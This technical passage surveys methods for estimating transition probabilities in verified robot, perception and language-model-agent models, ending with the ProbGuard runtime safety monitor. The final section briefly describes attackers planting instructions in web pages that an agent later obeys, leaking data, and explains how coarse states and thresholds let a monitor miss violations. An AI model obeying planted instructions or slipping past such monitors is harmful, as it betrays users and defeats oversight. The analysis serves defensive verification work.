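Hobor and colleagues largely corrected the intervals with conformal prediction. They took 30% of the questions, divided each error by the width of the model's interval, and used a high quantile of these ratios to stretch the intervals for the remaining questions. Coverage then came close to 95% in most cases. By their formula, a finite interval at 95% requires at least 19 questions with known answers, and with 30 the stretching factor is the largest ratio found. The guarantee also assumes that new questions resemble the old ones. An engineer can therefore use the method only with at least 19 comparable transition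 probabilities from logged systems, which are not available for a completely new kind of robot.

Lorenz and Fritz built Delphi panels entirely from language models, each playing a different kind of specialist. They tested the panels on the success rates of AI agents in computer-security tasks by giving them all but one of the published rates and asking for the missing one. For the two strongest models, the correlation between the estimated and true rates was between 0.91 and 0.98, and the average error was 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points. The ranges the panellists considered plausible contained the true rate in 39% to 80% of cases.

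These errors are small when success rates are spread across most of the scale, but too large to tell whether a failure probability is 1% or 3%. Estimating the probability of rare failures also usually requires extrapolation, whereas the panels were mostly interpolating between similar agents. On one benchmark, they did worst when the missing agent was better than every agent they had seen.

Hiding the names in a question can still show whether a model's estimate depends on knowledge of the subject. When Lorenz and Fritz hid the names of the agents and benchmarks, the correlations fell to 0.30 on one benchmark and below zero on the other two, so most of the useful information had come from the names. *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?* (2026) uses a similar control, asking for every estimate once with the real variable names and once with names such as "feature_1". An engineer could do the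 same with the names of states and actions. If the estimates hardly change, they don't come from knowledge of the system.

Human panels aren't a firm standard for judging the models either. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, notes that groups of human experts on AI risk differ among themselves and lists calibration against known outcomes as a key unresolved challenge.

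### Turning a judgement into a prior

An expert's judgement is more useful if later data can revise it. For a single probability, the usual prior is a Beta distribution. Beta(*a*, *b*) represents the expert's opinion as *a* events in *a* + *b* imaginary trials, and its mean is *a*/(*a* + *b*). Its density is proportional to *p*^(*a*−1) (1 − *p*)^(*b*−1). Observing *k* events in *n* real trials multiplies this by *p*^*k* (1 − *p*)^(*n*−*k*), so the engineer can update the prior by adding the real counts to the imaginary ones, which gives Beta(*a* + *k*, *b* + *n* − *k*).

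Suppose an expert estimates that a robot fails in about 2% of runs, and we count this opinion as 100 trials. The prior is then Beta(2, 98). After 300 runs without a failure it becomes Beta(2, 398), and the mean drops to 2/400, or 0.5%. If we count the opinion as 1,000 trials instead, the prior is Beta(20, 980), and after the same runs the mean drops only to 20/1,300, or about 1.5%.

The two results can lead to different decisions. Under the weaker prior, the failure rate is below 1.2% with 95% probability. Under the stronger one, the 95% limit is 2.1%, which is too high to establish that the failure rate meets a 2% requirement. These probabilities are degrees of belief that depend on the prior, unlike the confidence level of a Clopper-Pearson interval.

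Few people can say how many trials their opinion is equivalent to, so the engineer works it out from the quantiles. A 90% range of 0.4% to 4.7% corresponds to Beta(2, 98), and a range of 1.3% to 2.8% to Beta(20, 980). If an expert's 90% ranges contain the true answers to the test questions only half the time, and the errors are roughly normal, the ranges should be about 2.4 times as wide. The width shrinks with the square root of the number of trials, so the opinion counts for only about a sixth as many trials as it first appeared to. For Beta(20, 980), the apparent 1,000 trials become about 170, and 300 clean runs would then lower the mean to 0.7% instead of 1.5%.

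For a state with several successors, the Dirichlet distribution does the same job with one imaginary count for each. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments*, write the revised estimate for successor *j* in a form equivalent to

(*n*₀*p*₀ⱼ + *n*ⱼ) / (*n*₀ + *n*),

where *p*₀ⱼ is the prior estimate, *n*₀ is the number of imaginary observations, and *n*ⱼ of the *n* real observations went to *j*.

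For example, the designers of the doorway robot might expect a blocked robot to return to the doorway, wait or give up with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and give this opinion the weight of 20 observations. The imaginary counts are then 12, 6 and 2. If a short trial in the hospital produces counts of 12, 12 and 6, the totals are 24, 18 and 8 out of 50, and the new estimates are 0.48, 0.36 and 0.16. If the doorway is blocked on one approach in ten, the robot's failure probability is 0.016 using the designers' estimates, 0.036 using the trial data alone and 0.027 using the combined estimates.

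The imaginary counts also give the locked door a nonzero probability even if it is never observed. If the designers rate it at 1 in 100 and give that estimate the weight of 100 observations, its probability after 1,120 approaches without a locked door is 1/1,220, or about 0.0008. The standard practice of giving every successor an imaginary count of 1 can distort the model when data are scarce. With 100 real observations and 50 successors that never occurred, it assigns about a third of the probability to those 50 successors.

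### Using several priors at once

Often there is no good reason to choose one prior over another that is nearly the same. *Using Large Language Models to Suggest Informative Prior Distributions in Bayesian Statistics* (2025) prompts language models for at least two sets of priors, with the strengths and weaknesses of each. Zhao and colleagues go further and use every prior whose mean and strength lie within stated ranges. This gives a range of revised estimates, which they put through the formula for the verified property.

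The case study is an underwater robot that looks for a panel and turns its valves. In one state, the robot searches at normal speed and has some probability of finding the panel on each step. The prior range for this probability was 0.01 to 0.1, and the prior was given the weight of 100 to 300 observations. In 49 earlier missions, the robot found the panel in 85 of 1,566 steps, a frequency of 0.054. The lowest revised estimate is (300 × 0.01 + 85)/1,866 = 0.047, and the highest is (300 × 0.1 + 85)/1,866 = 0.062.

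When the data contradict the priors, the range can widen. Take a prior range of 0.1 to 0.4, again worth 100 to 300 observations. If 30 of 100 new observations are events, the range narrows to between 0.15 and 0.375. If 80 are events, it widens slightly, to between 0.275 and 0.6. A single prior of 0.25 worth 200 observations would move to 0.43, with no sign of the conflict. The widening gives the engineer a reason to question the prior, but it doesn't correct the estimate, because the new range still excludes the observed frequency of 0.8.

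The width of the range measures only how much the choice of prior matters, although Zhao and colleagues say it measures the estimation error. The range for finding the panel is 0.015 wide, while a 95% confidence interval for 85 events in 1,566 steps is about 0.022 wide. The relative gap grows with more data, because the range narrows in proportion to 1/*n* and the confidence interval only to 1/√*n*.

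In the case study, for example, one transition had a true probability of 0.001, but the published range is 0.0014 to 0.0032. These figures are consistent with the transition occurring twice in nearly 1,300 observations. The Clopper-Pearson interval for that count is 0.0002 to 0.0056, which contains the true value. An engineer who uses sets of priors should therefore calculate an interval for each extreme prior, not just a mean.

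### Catastrophes that have never happened

Zhao and colleagues treat catastrophic failures separately. The probability of such a failure may be between one in 100,000 and one in a billion per step, so one will seldom occur even during long operation. If one does, the designers usually change the robot, and the old data no longer apply. The data for the current version therefore almost always contain no catastrophic failures, whether or not the robot is safe.

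With such data, an ordinary Bayesian estimate depends mainly on the part of the prior close to zero, which nobody can check. Two experts may both expect a failure rate of 2%, where one opinion counts as much as 100 trials and the other as much as 5. After 300 runs without a failure, the first expert's estimate is 2/400, or 0.5%, and the second's is 0.1/305, or about 0.03%. The less certain expert gets the more optimistic estimate because that expert's prior, Beta(0.1, 4.9), puts most of its probability very close to zero, and the failure-free runs remove most of the rest.

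Conservative Bayesian inference avoids choosing the whole shape. The expert states only one belief, for example a probability θ that this catastrophic failure is impossible. Many priors agree with that statement, and the method uses the one that gives the highest estimate after the data. That prior has only two possible values, 0 with probability θ and some failure rate *q* with probability 1 − θ. After *n* steps without a failure, the expected failure rate is

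(1 − θ)*q*(1 − *q*)ⁿ / (θ + (1 − θ)(1 − *q*)ⁿ).

A large *q* would probably have caused a failure already, and a very small *q* does little harm. The worst value lies between them, near 1/(*n* + 1). Dropping the second term in the denominator and inserting this value gives a simple upper bound of

(1 − θ)/θ × 1/(*n* + 1) × (1 − 1/(*n* + 1))ⁿ,

which for large *n* is about 0.37(1 − θ)/(θ*n*).

In the case study, θ was 0.9 and the estimate was 0.000032 per step in the unsafe state, where the water is too muddy for the robot to see well. This estimate was conservative, at about three times the true value of 0.00001. For the next mission as a whole, Zhao and colleagues calculated a success probability between 0.857 and 0.961 and a probability of catastrophic failure between 0.0008 and 0.0016.

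The method is conservative only for someone who holds the stated belief. Lowering θ from 0.9 to 0.5 makes the bound nine times as high. In the case study the belief was false, since the failure was possible. The formula puts the bound below the true value after about 4,100 steps in the unsafe state without a failure, which would take roughly 160 missions at the rate seen in the first 49. The chance of seeing no failure in that many steps is 96%. The rule of three, which uses no prior belief, gives an upper bound of 0.0007 on the failure probability after the same number of steps.

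An expert may reasonably believe that a failure from a software fault is impossible, because the program either contains the fault or does not. That belief is much harder to defend for a collision in a strong current. The expert can instead state an upper bound, such as 90% confidence that the failure probability is at most 0.001. Zhao and colleagues note that each form of belief has its own worst-case prior.

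The study describes its data as coming from a real deployment of underwater vehicles, but all 50 missions were simulated from assumed probabilities that refer to information from a real project. The study therefore tests whether the estimators recover known numbers, not whether the model describes a robot in the sea.

### Physical laws and simulators

Physics can sometimes supply a transition probability directly. If a robot's motor fails at a constant rate and lasts 10,000 hours on average, it fails in any given second with probability 1/36,000,000, and during a five-hour mission with probability 0.0005. But the constant rate is an assumption, and the average life usually comes from tests in cleaner and cooler conditions than the robot will meet.

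More often, physics lets an engineer replace an unknown probability with one that is easier to observe. A robot that travels at 1.5 metres per second and brakes at 1.5 metres per second squared needs 0.75 metres to stop, ignoring reaction time, so it hits a person who steps out closer than that. The engineer can then count how often people step out that close instead of waiting for collisions.

For more complicated actions, engineers can run a detailed simulator and count the outcomes. Hoffmann, Ireland and colleagues did this in *Autonomous Agent Behaviour Modelled in PRISM* for a drone that searches an arena, picks up objects and carries them to a depot. An action such as "approach the object" involves camera work, navigation and flight control. The team simulated each such action separately to get its duration and battery use, and put only those figures in the model for PRISM, a model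 checker. Durations in the model must be whole numbers, so the team rounded each one both up and down and left the choice between the two values open, which produces a lower and an upper result.

With three objects and a 900-second limit, the probability of success was between 0.679 and 0.761. PRISM took about eight minutes to build the model, which has 116 million states, and five to fourteen minutes to check each property. Running the full simulator 10,000 times would have taken more than two weeks. Hoffmann and colleagues left for later work a proof that results from the abstract model carry over to the simulation.

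Fraser, Giaquinta and colleagues describe the simulator in more detail in *Collaborative Models for Autonomous Systems Controller Synthesis*. They ran it 2,000 times and recorded a rotor fault in 3.35% of missions and a gripper fault during transport in 1.05%. They used these figures in the abstract model and report that its results agreed with the simulator's. This agreement is a weak test of the fault probabilities, because they came from the same runs. The estimates are also uncertain, since 21 gripper faults in 2,000 runs are compatible with a fault probability anywhere from about 0.65% to 1.6%.

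The larger uncertainty comes from the simulator. Its rotor and gripper faults are assumed to follow a geometric distribution, its battery drains at a constant rate, and its drone measures its own position perfectly. Ten times as many runs would narrow the interval around 1.05%, but would not show how often a real gripper fails. The simulated arena copies a real laboratory with motion-capture cameras, but neither paper reports a comparison with real flights.

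Fraser and colleagues carried out a more demanding check of the abstraction. They used PRISM to find the search strategy with the shortest expected mission time, then compared it with a fixed search pattern in the simulator, running 4,000 missions for each. The average time fell from 178 to 139 seconds, as intended, but the success rate also fell, from 69.7% to 63.3%.

Much of this loss came from the simulator's random faults, which the abstract model left out. As a result, in 332 missions the drone reached a situation for which the strategy had no action, and Fraser and colleagues counted these missions as failures. They also tried a version that returned to the fixed pattern in such cases. Its published success rate is again 63.3%, but the listed outcomes then add up to only 96%. Nearly half of the 332 missions succeeded after the switch, which implies a success rate of about 67%. The abstract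 model was accurate enough to find a faster route but did not predict the lower success rate.

### Models of people

Engineers cannot look up equations of motion for people near a robot. Junges, Jansen and colleagues took the probabilities in *Model Checking For Safe Navigation Among Humans* from experiments in which volunteers walked along a virtual pavement, avoiding obstacles and collecting litter. Earlier researchers had used these data to estimate how strongly people value each task and how well each movement serves that task, given the distance and angle to the nearest object. For every position, the model adds up these values to score the options "left", "straight on" and "right".

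The softmax formula turns the scores into probabilities. The probability of a movement with score *q* is proportional to e^(*q*/τ), where the temperature τ controls how random the person's movements are. Scores of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.5 give probabilities of about 0.73, 0.27 and 0.005 at a temperature of 0.1, and about 0.40, 0.36 and 0.24 at a temperature of 1. Because the temperature changes every transition probability in the model, it belongs near the top of the engineer's ranking.

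Junges and colleagues leave the person's choice open where the data don't determine it, for instance when two obstacles are equally near or when no volunteer was ever in a similar situation. A wide gap between the lowest and highest results then means the missing data matter. Adding a robot turns the model into a game in which the robot must succeed however these open choices turn out. The games were very large, and some took days to solve.

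For a small grid, they removed the open choices with a fixed rule about which object a person attends to. They then calculated that, with one strategy, the robot crosses without a collision with probability 0.92 within 10 steps and 0.93 within 30 steps. With a more patient strategy, these probabilities are 0.90 and 0.99.

These figures depend on how the simulated person responds to the robot. Junges and colleagues considered a person who ignores the robot and one who avoids it as if it were a stationary obstacle. A real pedestrian might instead stop to let the robot pass or step aside in the same direction as it does.

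Junges and colleagues did not compare the human model with real pedestrians, but checking the model on its own exposed several faults. The simulated people walked in wavy lines, and most needed more than 30 steps to cross a grid of 20 by 20 cells. In many cases they had a substantial probability of walking off the edge, because the learned scores do not account for the edge. Some scores were outliers that caused strange behaviour in particular arrangements of objects. Junges and colleagues also suspect that the model contradicts some of the published observations of the volunteers.

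This check takes little effort and doesn't require a robot. Before verifying anything with a human model, an engineer can use the model checker to compute how long a modelled person takes to cross an empty corridor, or how often one walks into a wall, and compare the results with an afternoon's observation of real people.

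## Modelling the errors of a learned perception system

The simulated drone in the last section measured its own position perfectly. Many real robots, cars and aircraft use a neural network, a program that learned its behaviour from examples, to work out from camera images where they are or what is in front of them. The network sometimes makes mistakes and the controller acts on them, so a model of the whole system needs a probability for each kind of mistake.

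### Replacing the camera with a table

The error probabilities of a learned perception system are hard to derive from physics. An engineer would have to know how likely every possible image is at a given spot and what the network outputs for each. The same spot on a taxiway looks different at noon, at dusk and in the rain, and a single colour image of 360 by 200 pixels consists of 216,000 numbers. In *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) note that tools for proving properties of neural networks generally handle only networks of modest size, and that realistic sensors are hard to model when conditions change.

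Some researchers model the images anyway. Estornell, Jung and Everett (2025), in *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations*, construct an explicit mapping from states to images. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) uses a surrogate for the perception system, with random inputs that represent everything not included in the state. The proofs therefore cover only the images or observations that the mapping or surrogate can produce.

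The usual substitute leaves out the images and describes only the errors. *Control Analysis and Design for Autonomous Vehicles Subject to Imperfect AI-Based Perception* (2025) explains that sensing and perception are too complicated to include in an analysis of the whole vehicle, while the statistics of their errors are not. The engineer collects images for which the true situation is known, runs the network on them and counts how often it reports each situation as each possible output. The resulting table is called a confusion matrix, and developers routinely make one to evaluate a network. Dividing each count by its row total gives transition probabilities. *Leveraging Classification Metrics for Quantitative System-Level Analysis with Temporal Logic Specifications* (2021) built a Markov chain from such a table and analysed it with an ordinary model checker.

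### An aircraft that steers by camera

Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, applied this method to TaxiNet, a network in an experimental Boeing system that keeps an aircraft on the centre line of a taxiway. From each image, TaxiNet estimates the aircraft's distance from the line and its angle to it. The researchers sorted the distances into five classes (centre, left, far left, right and far right) and the angles into three. They then ran the network on 11,108 images from Boeing. The table for the angle is:

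| True heading | Images | Reported straight | Reported left | Reported right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| straight | 7,035 | 67.5% | 30.4% | 2.1% |
| left | 2,101 | 4.3% | 95.7% | 0% |
| right | 1,972 | 37.7% | 10.7% | 51.6% |

A similar table covers position. The model treats the position and heading errors in an image as independent, although Păsăreanu and colleagues note that a single table for both would be more precise.

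In each step of the model, the tables produce a reported position and heading, the controller uses the report to choose between going straight, turning left and turning right, and simple rules of motion move the aircraft from its true state. If α(s, y) is the probability of report *y* in true state *s*, the transition probability is

P(s, s′) = Σ α(s, y),

where the sum covers every report *y* that makes the controller choose an action leading from *s* to *s′*. The size of the table depends only on the number of states and reports, so a larger network would not make the model any larger.

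Păsăreanu and colleagues checked two properties: the probability that the aircraft leaves the taxiway (moves more than 8 metres from the line) and the probability that it turns more than 35 degrees away from the line. The aircraft starts at the centre, heading straight. From the published code, we can calculate the results for a run of three moves by hand.

The most likely way off the taxiway begins with an unnecessary right turn. The controller makes this turn mainly when the network reports the position correctly but the heading as left, which has probability 0.842 × 0.304 = 0.256. Other misreadings raise the total to 0.266. The aircraft is now on the right and heading right. It should turn back, but with probability 0.199 the reports lead the controller to go straight on, and the aircraft drifts to the far right. With probability 0.172 the same thing happens again and it leaves the taxiway.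 The product is

0.266 × 0.199 × 0.172 = 0.0091,

and all other routes together add less than 0.0001. The probability of turning too far within three moves is 0.017. These figures are high for an aircraft, but the model's dynamics are very coarse, since one wrong turn immediately moves the aircraft into the next position class.

The researchers also used FACT, which computes confidence intervals from a formula, on runs of this length. We can estimate the effect of sampling error from the counts. If all the rows together have 95% confidence and every probability can take its least favourable value at once, the estimate of 0.0091 widens to a range of about 0.006 to 0.013. If the errors partly cancel, the range is about 0.008 to 0.010. Most of this uncertainty comes from the row for aircraft heading right, because the route uses it twice and it contains only 1,972 images.

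FACT could not handle longer runs within two hours, while PRISM, without intervals, checked a run about ten times as long in less than 0.1 seconds. To keep the formula manageable, the researchers left out errors that never occurred in the data, such as reporting an aircraft on the far left as being on the right. When they tested the property about turning too far in an even shorter run, including these errors hardly changed the interval but increased the computing time from 6 seconds to 141. This gives some support for leaving them out in short runs, but by the rule of three, an error that never occurred in 398 far-left images could still have a rate of up to 0.75%.

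The study also tested a guard that rejects suspicious images. The researchers used a separate set of images to find which neuron values inside the network had accompanied large errors, and wrote rules to detect them. If an image matches a rule, the system takes another image, and after ten rejections in a row it aborts. The guard accepted 82.1% of the images, and accuracy on the heading rose from 70% to 76%. With the new tables, the probability of leaving the taxiway within three moves fell from 0.009 to 0.004.

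### Two gaps between the table and the detector

TaxiNet's table has one row for "far right", but the network's accuracy may vary within that class. In *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025) point out that a table can make a system look safer than it is, because the counts contain sampling error and each row gives only the average over a range of real situations. Their example is a car that brakes automatically when a detector sees a stationary obstacle. The detector is more likely to see the obstacle from nearby, so they divide the distance into bins and estimate a detection probability for each.

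For the sampling error, they compute a Clopper-Pearson interval for every bin and divide the permitted error probability among the bins. For the variation inside a bin, they fit a logistic regression to all the data, which gives a smooth S-shaped curve of detection probability against distance. They then widen each bin's interval by δ at both ends, where δ is the difference between the curve's highest and lowest values in that bin. This is enough if δ is at least as large as the true variation, because the bin's average detection probability lies between the lowest and highest true values, so neither can be more than δ away from the average.

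In their synthetic test, the true detection probability at a distance of *x* metres is 1 / (1 + e^(0.1(*x* − 35))), which is 0.62 at 30 metres and 0.38 at 40 metres. Suppose a bin covers this whole range, and the detector sees the obstacle in 500 of 1,000 frames. The ordinary 95% interval is 0.47 to 0.53, which excludes the true probability at most distances in the bin. Widening it by δ = 0.245 on each side gives 0.22 to 0.78, which contains the true probability at every distance but is more than twice as wide as necessary. A bin from 35 to 36 metres might have only 100 frames, 49 of them with a detection. Its widened interval is then about 0.36 to 0.62. Narrower bins give tighter intervals here, even with a tenth of the data in each, but they make the model larger.

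Cleaveland and colleagues put these ranges into an interval MDP and prove that, with at least the chosen confidence, the true probability of avoiding a collision lies between the lowest and highest probabilities the model checker computes. The proof assumes that the model of the controller and the car's motion includes all their possible behaviour, and that δ is large enough in every bin. They explain that, in practice, the second assumption means some logistic curve matches the detector. Even if one does, the fitted curve may be flatter than the true one, and the stated confidence doesn't account for that.

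They compared the full method with simpler versions, first on the synthetic detector and then on YOLO11, a widely used object detector, in the driving simulator CARLA. In CARLA, they drove towards a parked car 500 times at a constant 6 metres per second and recorded 181,000 detector outputs. They then tested the braking system in another 500 runs, starting 50 metres away at 20 metres per second. The car crashed in 330 of these runs, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.62 to 0.70 for the collision probability.

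| Method | Synthetic detector | YOLO11 in CARLA |
|---|---|---|
| intervals with enlargement | contains the true value at every bin width | contains the true value at every bin width |
| intervals without enlargement | only for very narrow bins | only for narrow bins |
| point estimates | similar, with narrower ranges | never |
| the regression's own confidence intervals | almost the same as using the true probabilities | fails for narrow bins |

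As the last row shows, the synthetic test favours the regression because the true curve there is logistic, so the regression can match it almost exactly. A real detector may not follow such a curve. The full method uses the regression only to estimate how much the detection probability changes within a bin. It also has some margin for error, since 70% of the enlargement was still enough in the synthetic test.

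500 runs are enough to measure a collision rate of 66%, but a result at that rate is little evidence of how the method performs when failures are rare. If a detector misses one frame in 1,000 and δ is 0.01, the upper limit of the enlarged interval is more than one missed frame in 100. A model checker that uses this limit for three frames in a row overestimates the probability of missing all three by a factor of more than 1,000. The result would still be safe to rely on, but a good braking system might never pass verification.

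### Errors that come in runs

Both studies draw each output of the detector afresh, with a probability that depends only on the current state. Suppose a detector misses an obstacle in 10% of frames, and the car crashes if it misses three in a row. If the misses are independent, any given three frames are all misses with probability 0.1³ = 0.001. But whatever hid the obstacle in one frame, such as glare, is probably still there in the next. If another miss follows each miss with probability 0.8, the result is

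0.1 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.064,

which is 64 times as high. Both detectors have exactly the same confusion matrix.

The difference grows with the length of the run. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) describes a car whose tracking software drops an obstacle after nine consecutive misses and which crashes after another five. Fourteen misses in a row have probability 10⁻¹⁴ if they are independent, but 0.1 × 0.8¹³ = 0.0055 if each miss raises the probability of the next to 0.8. Dependence can also make a system safer. If a single miss in 20 frames counts as a failure, the detector with independent misses fails with probability 0.88 and the one with dependent misses with probability 0.41, because its misses are concentrated in fewer runs.

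The same assumption affects the guard in the TaxiNet study. In the model, the guard rejects each image independently with probability 0.179, so the probability of ten rejections in a row, after which the system gives up, is 0.179¹⁰, or about 3 in 100 million. Păsăreanu and colleagues take this very small probability as a sign that the guard works well. But consecutive images show almost the same scene in almost the same light. If another rejection followed each rejection with probability 0.8, the system would give up with probability 0.024 each time it needed an image.

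Researchers in other fields had already described how perception errors are correlated. *Modelling Observation Correlations for Active Exploration and Robust Object Detection* (2014) attributes the correlation to features of the environment that the model omits. *Vehicular Multi-object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures* (2019) calls independence between time steps unrealistic for detectors that update frequently. *The missing link* (2021), which proposes a way to argue that a car's perception is safe, treats hazards as sequences of errors, while tests measure single frames. The formula that connects single-frame errors to sequences may therefore vary with conditions such as rain.

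As with the lunch-hour blockages, adding memory to the state fixes the model. Here the state records whether the detector missed the previous frame, so the model needs separate miss probabilities after a miss and after a detection. The first is 0.8, so the second must be 0.022 to keep the overall miss rate at 10%. An engineer can estimate both only from frames in their original order, not from a shuffled set of images. Only a tenth of the frames come after a miss, so estimating the 0.8 to within ±0.01 requires about 6,100 such frames, or 61,000 in total. Remembering three frames creates eight possible histories, and some are rare. For example, "miss, detection, miss" appears about four times in 10,000 frames.

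A simple rule can reduce the number of values to estimate. The 2014 paper includes the probability that a detection is independent of earlier ones. In the simplest version, the detector repeats its previous output with probability *c* and otherwise makes a fresh draw. With *c* = 0.78 and a 10% miss rate, the probability of a miss is about 0.8 after a miss and 0.022 after a detection. One additional number, *c*, might therefore be enough for every distance, but the engineer still has to check whether real runs of misses follow the rule.

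Dependence also makes the intervals too narrow, as it did for doorway approaches on the same day. The 181,000 outputs in the CARLA experiment came from only 500 drives, and each drive contributed about nine successive frames to every 5-metre bin. If the correlation between frames from the same drive and bin were 0.5, the variance would be five times as large as the Clopper-Pearson formula assumes, and the intervals should be more than twice as wide. The enlargement may offset some of this error, but the proof does not account for it.

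### Putting the cause in the state

If the engineer knows why errors come in runs, the state can include the cause instead of the history. Watson and colleagues did this for TaxiNet by dividing its images into bright and dark ones and making a table for each group. The network reported the heading correctly in 91.25% of the bright images but only 53.87% of the dark ones. They calculated the probability that an aircraft strays too far from the centre line over two stretches of 20 steps, given a probability of at least 0.9 that it starts at the centre and heading straight.

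| Light | Highest error probability |
|---|---|
| bright throughout | 0.030 |
| bright, then dark | 0.323 |
| dark, then bright | 0.368 |
| dark throughout | 0.551 |
| drawn again at every step | 0.307 |

The last row comes from using a single table for all images, which amounts to switching the light on and off at random between frames. The result is ten times too high for a bright run and little more than half the figure for a dark one, but it is close to the average over both kinds of run. Judging by the accuracy figures, about 57% of the images were dark. If the same share of runs were entirely dark and the rest entirely bright, about 33% would fail. The average changes little because failure in the dark is so common that it does not take a long sequence of errors. For a rare failure that requires many consecutive errors, the single table could be wrong by orders of magnitude, as in the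 tracker example.

Separate tables also divide the data. The 398 images of an aircraft on the far left have to cover both kinds of light, and more conditions would leave fewer images for each. The engineer has to know which conditions matter, and any left unrecorded can still cause runs of errors. But the engineer doesn't need to know the order in which the conditions occur. Watson and colleagues prove that over *k* stretches in any order, the error probability is at most 1 − (1 − ε)^*k*. The bound requires a set of starting distributions such that, from any distribution in the set, every kind of stretch has an error probability of at most ε and, if no error occurs, ends in a distribution from the same set.

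### Images that stand in for the world

Păsăreanu and colleagues state as their main assumption that the test images for each state are independent samples from the distribution of images the camera will see in that state, and that this distribution does not change. Cleaveland and colleagues also need their data to represent the conditions of use, and their experiment largely guarantees this because the data and the test runs both come from CARLA, with the same red Toyota Prius as the obstacle. Their result is good evidence that the method works when the validation data match the conditions of use, but it does not measure how often YOLO11 would miss a parked lorry on a wet road. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (Peper, Miao and colleagues, 2025) points out that earlier perception models offer no guarantee once the distribution of images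 changes.

Even images from the right airport in the right weather can be misleading, just like a log collected under another policy. Suppose an engineer collects the images for "far right" by having a pilot steer the aircraft there, half of the time in bright light and half in the dark. In actual use, the aircraft gets there mostly because the network has misread earlier images, which happens far more often in the dark. If there are equal numbers of bright and dark runs, about 95% of the runs that end in an error are dark, based on the figures from Watson and colleagues. The row for "far right" would therefore understate the error rate in the situation where its accuracy matters most. To get the right mixture, the engineer can record images while the network steers and a pilot stands by to take over, although images of the most dangerous states will then accumulate slowly.

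## Estimating transition probabilities for language-model agents

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model repeatedly picks an action, such as opening a file or sending an email, and reads the result. Its complete state includes its instructions, everything it has written so far and everything its tools have returned. Two runs almost never produce exactly the same text, so an engineer counting transitions between complete states would see nearly all of them only once. To get useful counts, the engineer has to group the complete states into a few coarse ones, such as "confidential file open, email not yet sent".

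The counts also combine the language model's choices with the world's responses, which a log of the agent's runs records together. The taxiway model, by contrast, contains the controller's rules and needs estimates only for the camera's errors. The probabilities estimated from the log therefore apply to one combination of language model, prompt, tools and tasks. A new version of the language model can change all of these probabilities even if the environment stays the same.

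### How a coarse state hides danger

*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a household agent that must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. Three yes-or-no facts define the state: whether the stove is on, whether the agent is in the kitchen, and whether the time limit has passed.

Suppose a log with one row per minute contains 100 errands during which the stove was on (these numbers are invented). In 90 of them the agent came back after five minutes, and in the other 10 it stayed away past the limit. The state "stove on, agent away, limit not passed" has 550 rows, of which 90 end with a return and 10 with a violation. In the other 450, the state doesn't change, which delays the outcome without affecting its probability, so the chain gives a violation probability of 10/100, or 0.10.

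The chain's estimate of 0.10 is correct for an agent that has just left. After six minutes, every agent that was going to return in time has done so, and a violation is certain for any agent still out, but the chain still gives 0.10. A monitor that warns when the risk exceeds 30% therefore never warns, and one with a 5% threshold warns at the start of every errand. More data won't help, because 0.10 is the correct average for the state.

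One fix is to add a countdown to the state. If the chance of returning is 90/550 in every minute, the predicted risk is 17% when the agent leaves and 84% when one minute remains. Estimating a separate chance for each minute would give the true values of 10% and 100%, but it would divide the data among ten states. Each yes-or-no fact added to the state can double the number of states.

The text an agent has read can matter in the same way. Attackers sometimes plant instructions in a web page, and an agent that reads them may obey them later in the run. If 1% of runs include such a page and all of those end in a leak, a model whose states don't record what the agent has read will give every run a 1% risk of a leak.

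### Learning a chain from an agent's runs

ProbGuard, which Wang and colleagues first posted in August 2025, learns a Markov chain from logged runs and uses it to warn of violations before they happen. An expert first specifies which situations are unsafe, which yes-or-no facts (predicates) define the states, and which transitions are impossible, such as from "collision" to "reached destination". This took about 200 lines of code for household agents and 250 for driving.

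The program then translates each logged run into a sequence of states and counts the transitions. In the stove example, an agent in the kitchen with the stove off turned it on in 31 of 184 steps, or 16.85%. ProbGuard normally adds one to the count of every permitted transition.

In principle, sampling continues until the chain has a PAC guarantee, meaning that with probability at least 1 − δ, its probability of staying safe is within ε of the true one. The number of observations needed in each state grows with the square of a conditioning number, which measures how strongly errors in individual transition probabilities affect the long-run result. For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the conditioning number in the household tasks ranged from 1 to 481, and the guarantee required between 530 and about 100,000 runs.

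For driving, the conditioning number was between 10 million and 100 million. The program reads the car's state ten times a second, and the coarse state stays the same in more than 99.9% of steps, so tiny errors in the remaining transitions accumulate. No one could collect enough data to offset this, so for driving Wang and colleagues leave out the imaginary observations and guarantee only one property, which takes 185 to 1,016 runs.

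The lower figure is the sample size that Hoeffding's inequality requires for estimating a single proportion to within ±0.1 at 95% confidence. Counting how many of 185 runs stayed safe would therefore give an equally strong guarantee for a run as a whole. The chain is useful because it also gives an estimate during a run, when there is still time to act.

Before each decision, the monitor determines the current state and looks up the probability of staying safe from there. If the probability is below a threshold, as in one example where it is 0.86 and the threshold is 0.9, the monitor adds a warning to the agent's prompt. The warning includes the safety rule, the current state and the transition that makes that state risky. The monitor can also stop the agent.

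The PAC guarantee covers the abstract chain under the conditions in which the engineer collected the runs. Wang and colleagues state that it does not cover errors caused by a poor choice of states, so a chain could satisfy it and still assign a 10% risk to an agent that is certain to break the stove rule. By default, the runs use a uniform sample of the possible inputs, which is unlikely to match what users ask for. An error of 0.1 is also large for a safety monitor. If the true probability of staying safe is 0.82, the chain may give 0.92, and a monitor that warns below 0.9 will not issue a warning.

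Wang and colleagues used only 30 runs per scenario or task to see whether the monitor is useful with little data, so their experiments don't test the guarantee. With 30 runs, Hoeffding's margin for a single proportion is ±0.25.

### What the warnings achieved

The driving tests used Apollo, a driving system that combines neural networks with handwritten rules and contains no language model. Seven scenarios ended in a violation, and the monitor issued a warning beforehand in all of them. Wang and colleagues also ran the monitor on safe drives from six scenarios to count false alarms.

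| Warns if probability of staying safe is below | Average warning time across scenarios | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.01 to 15.84 seconds | 0% |
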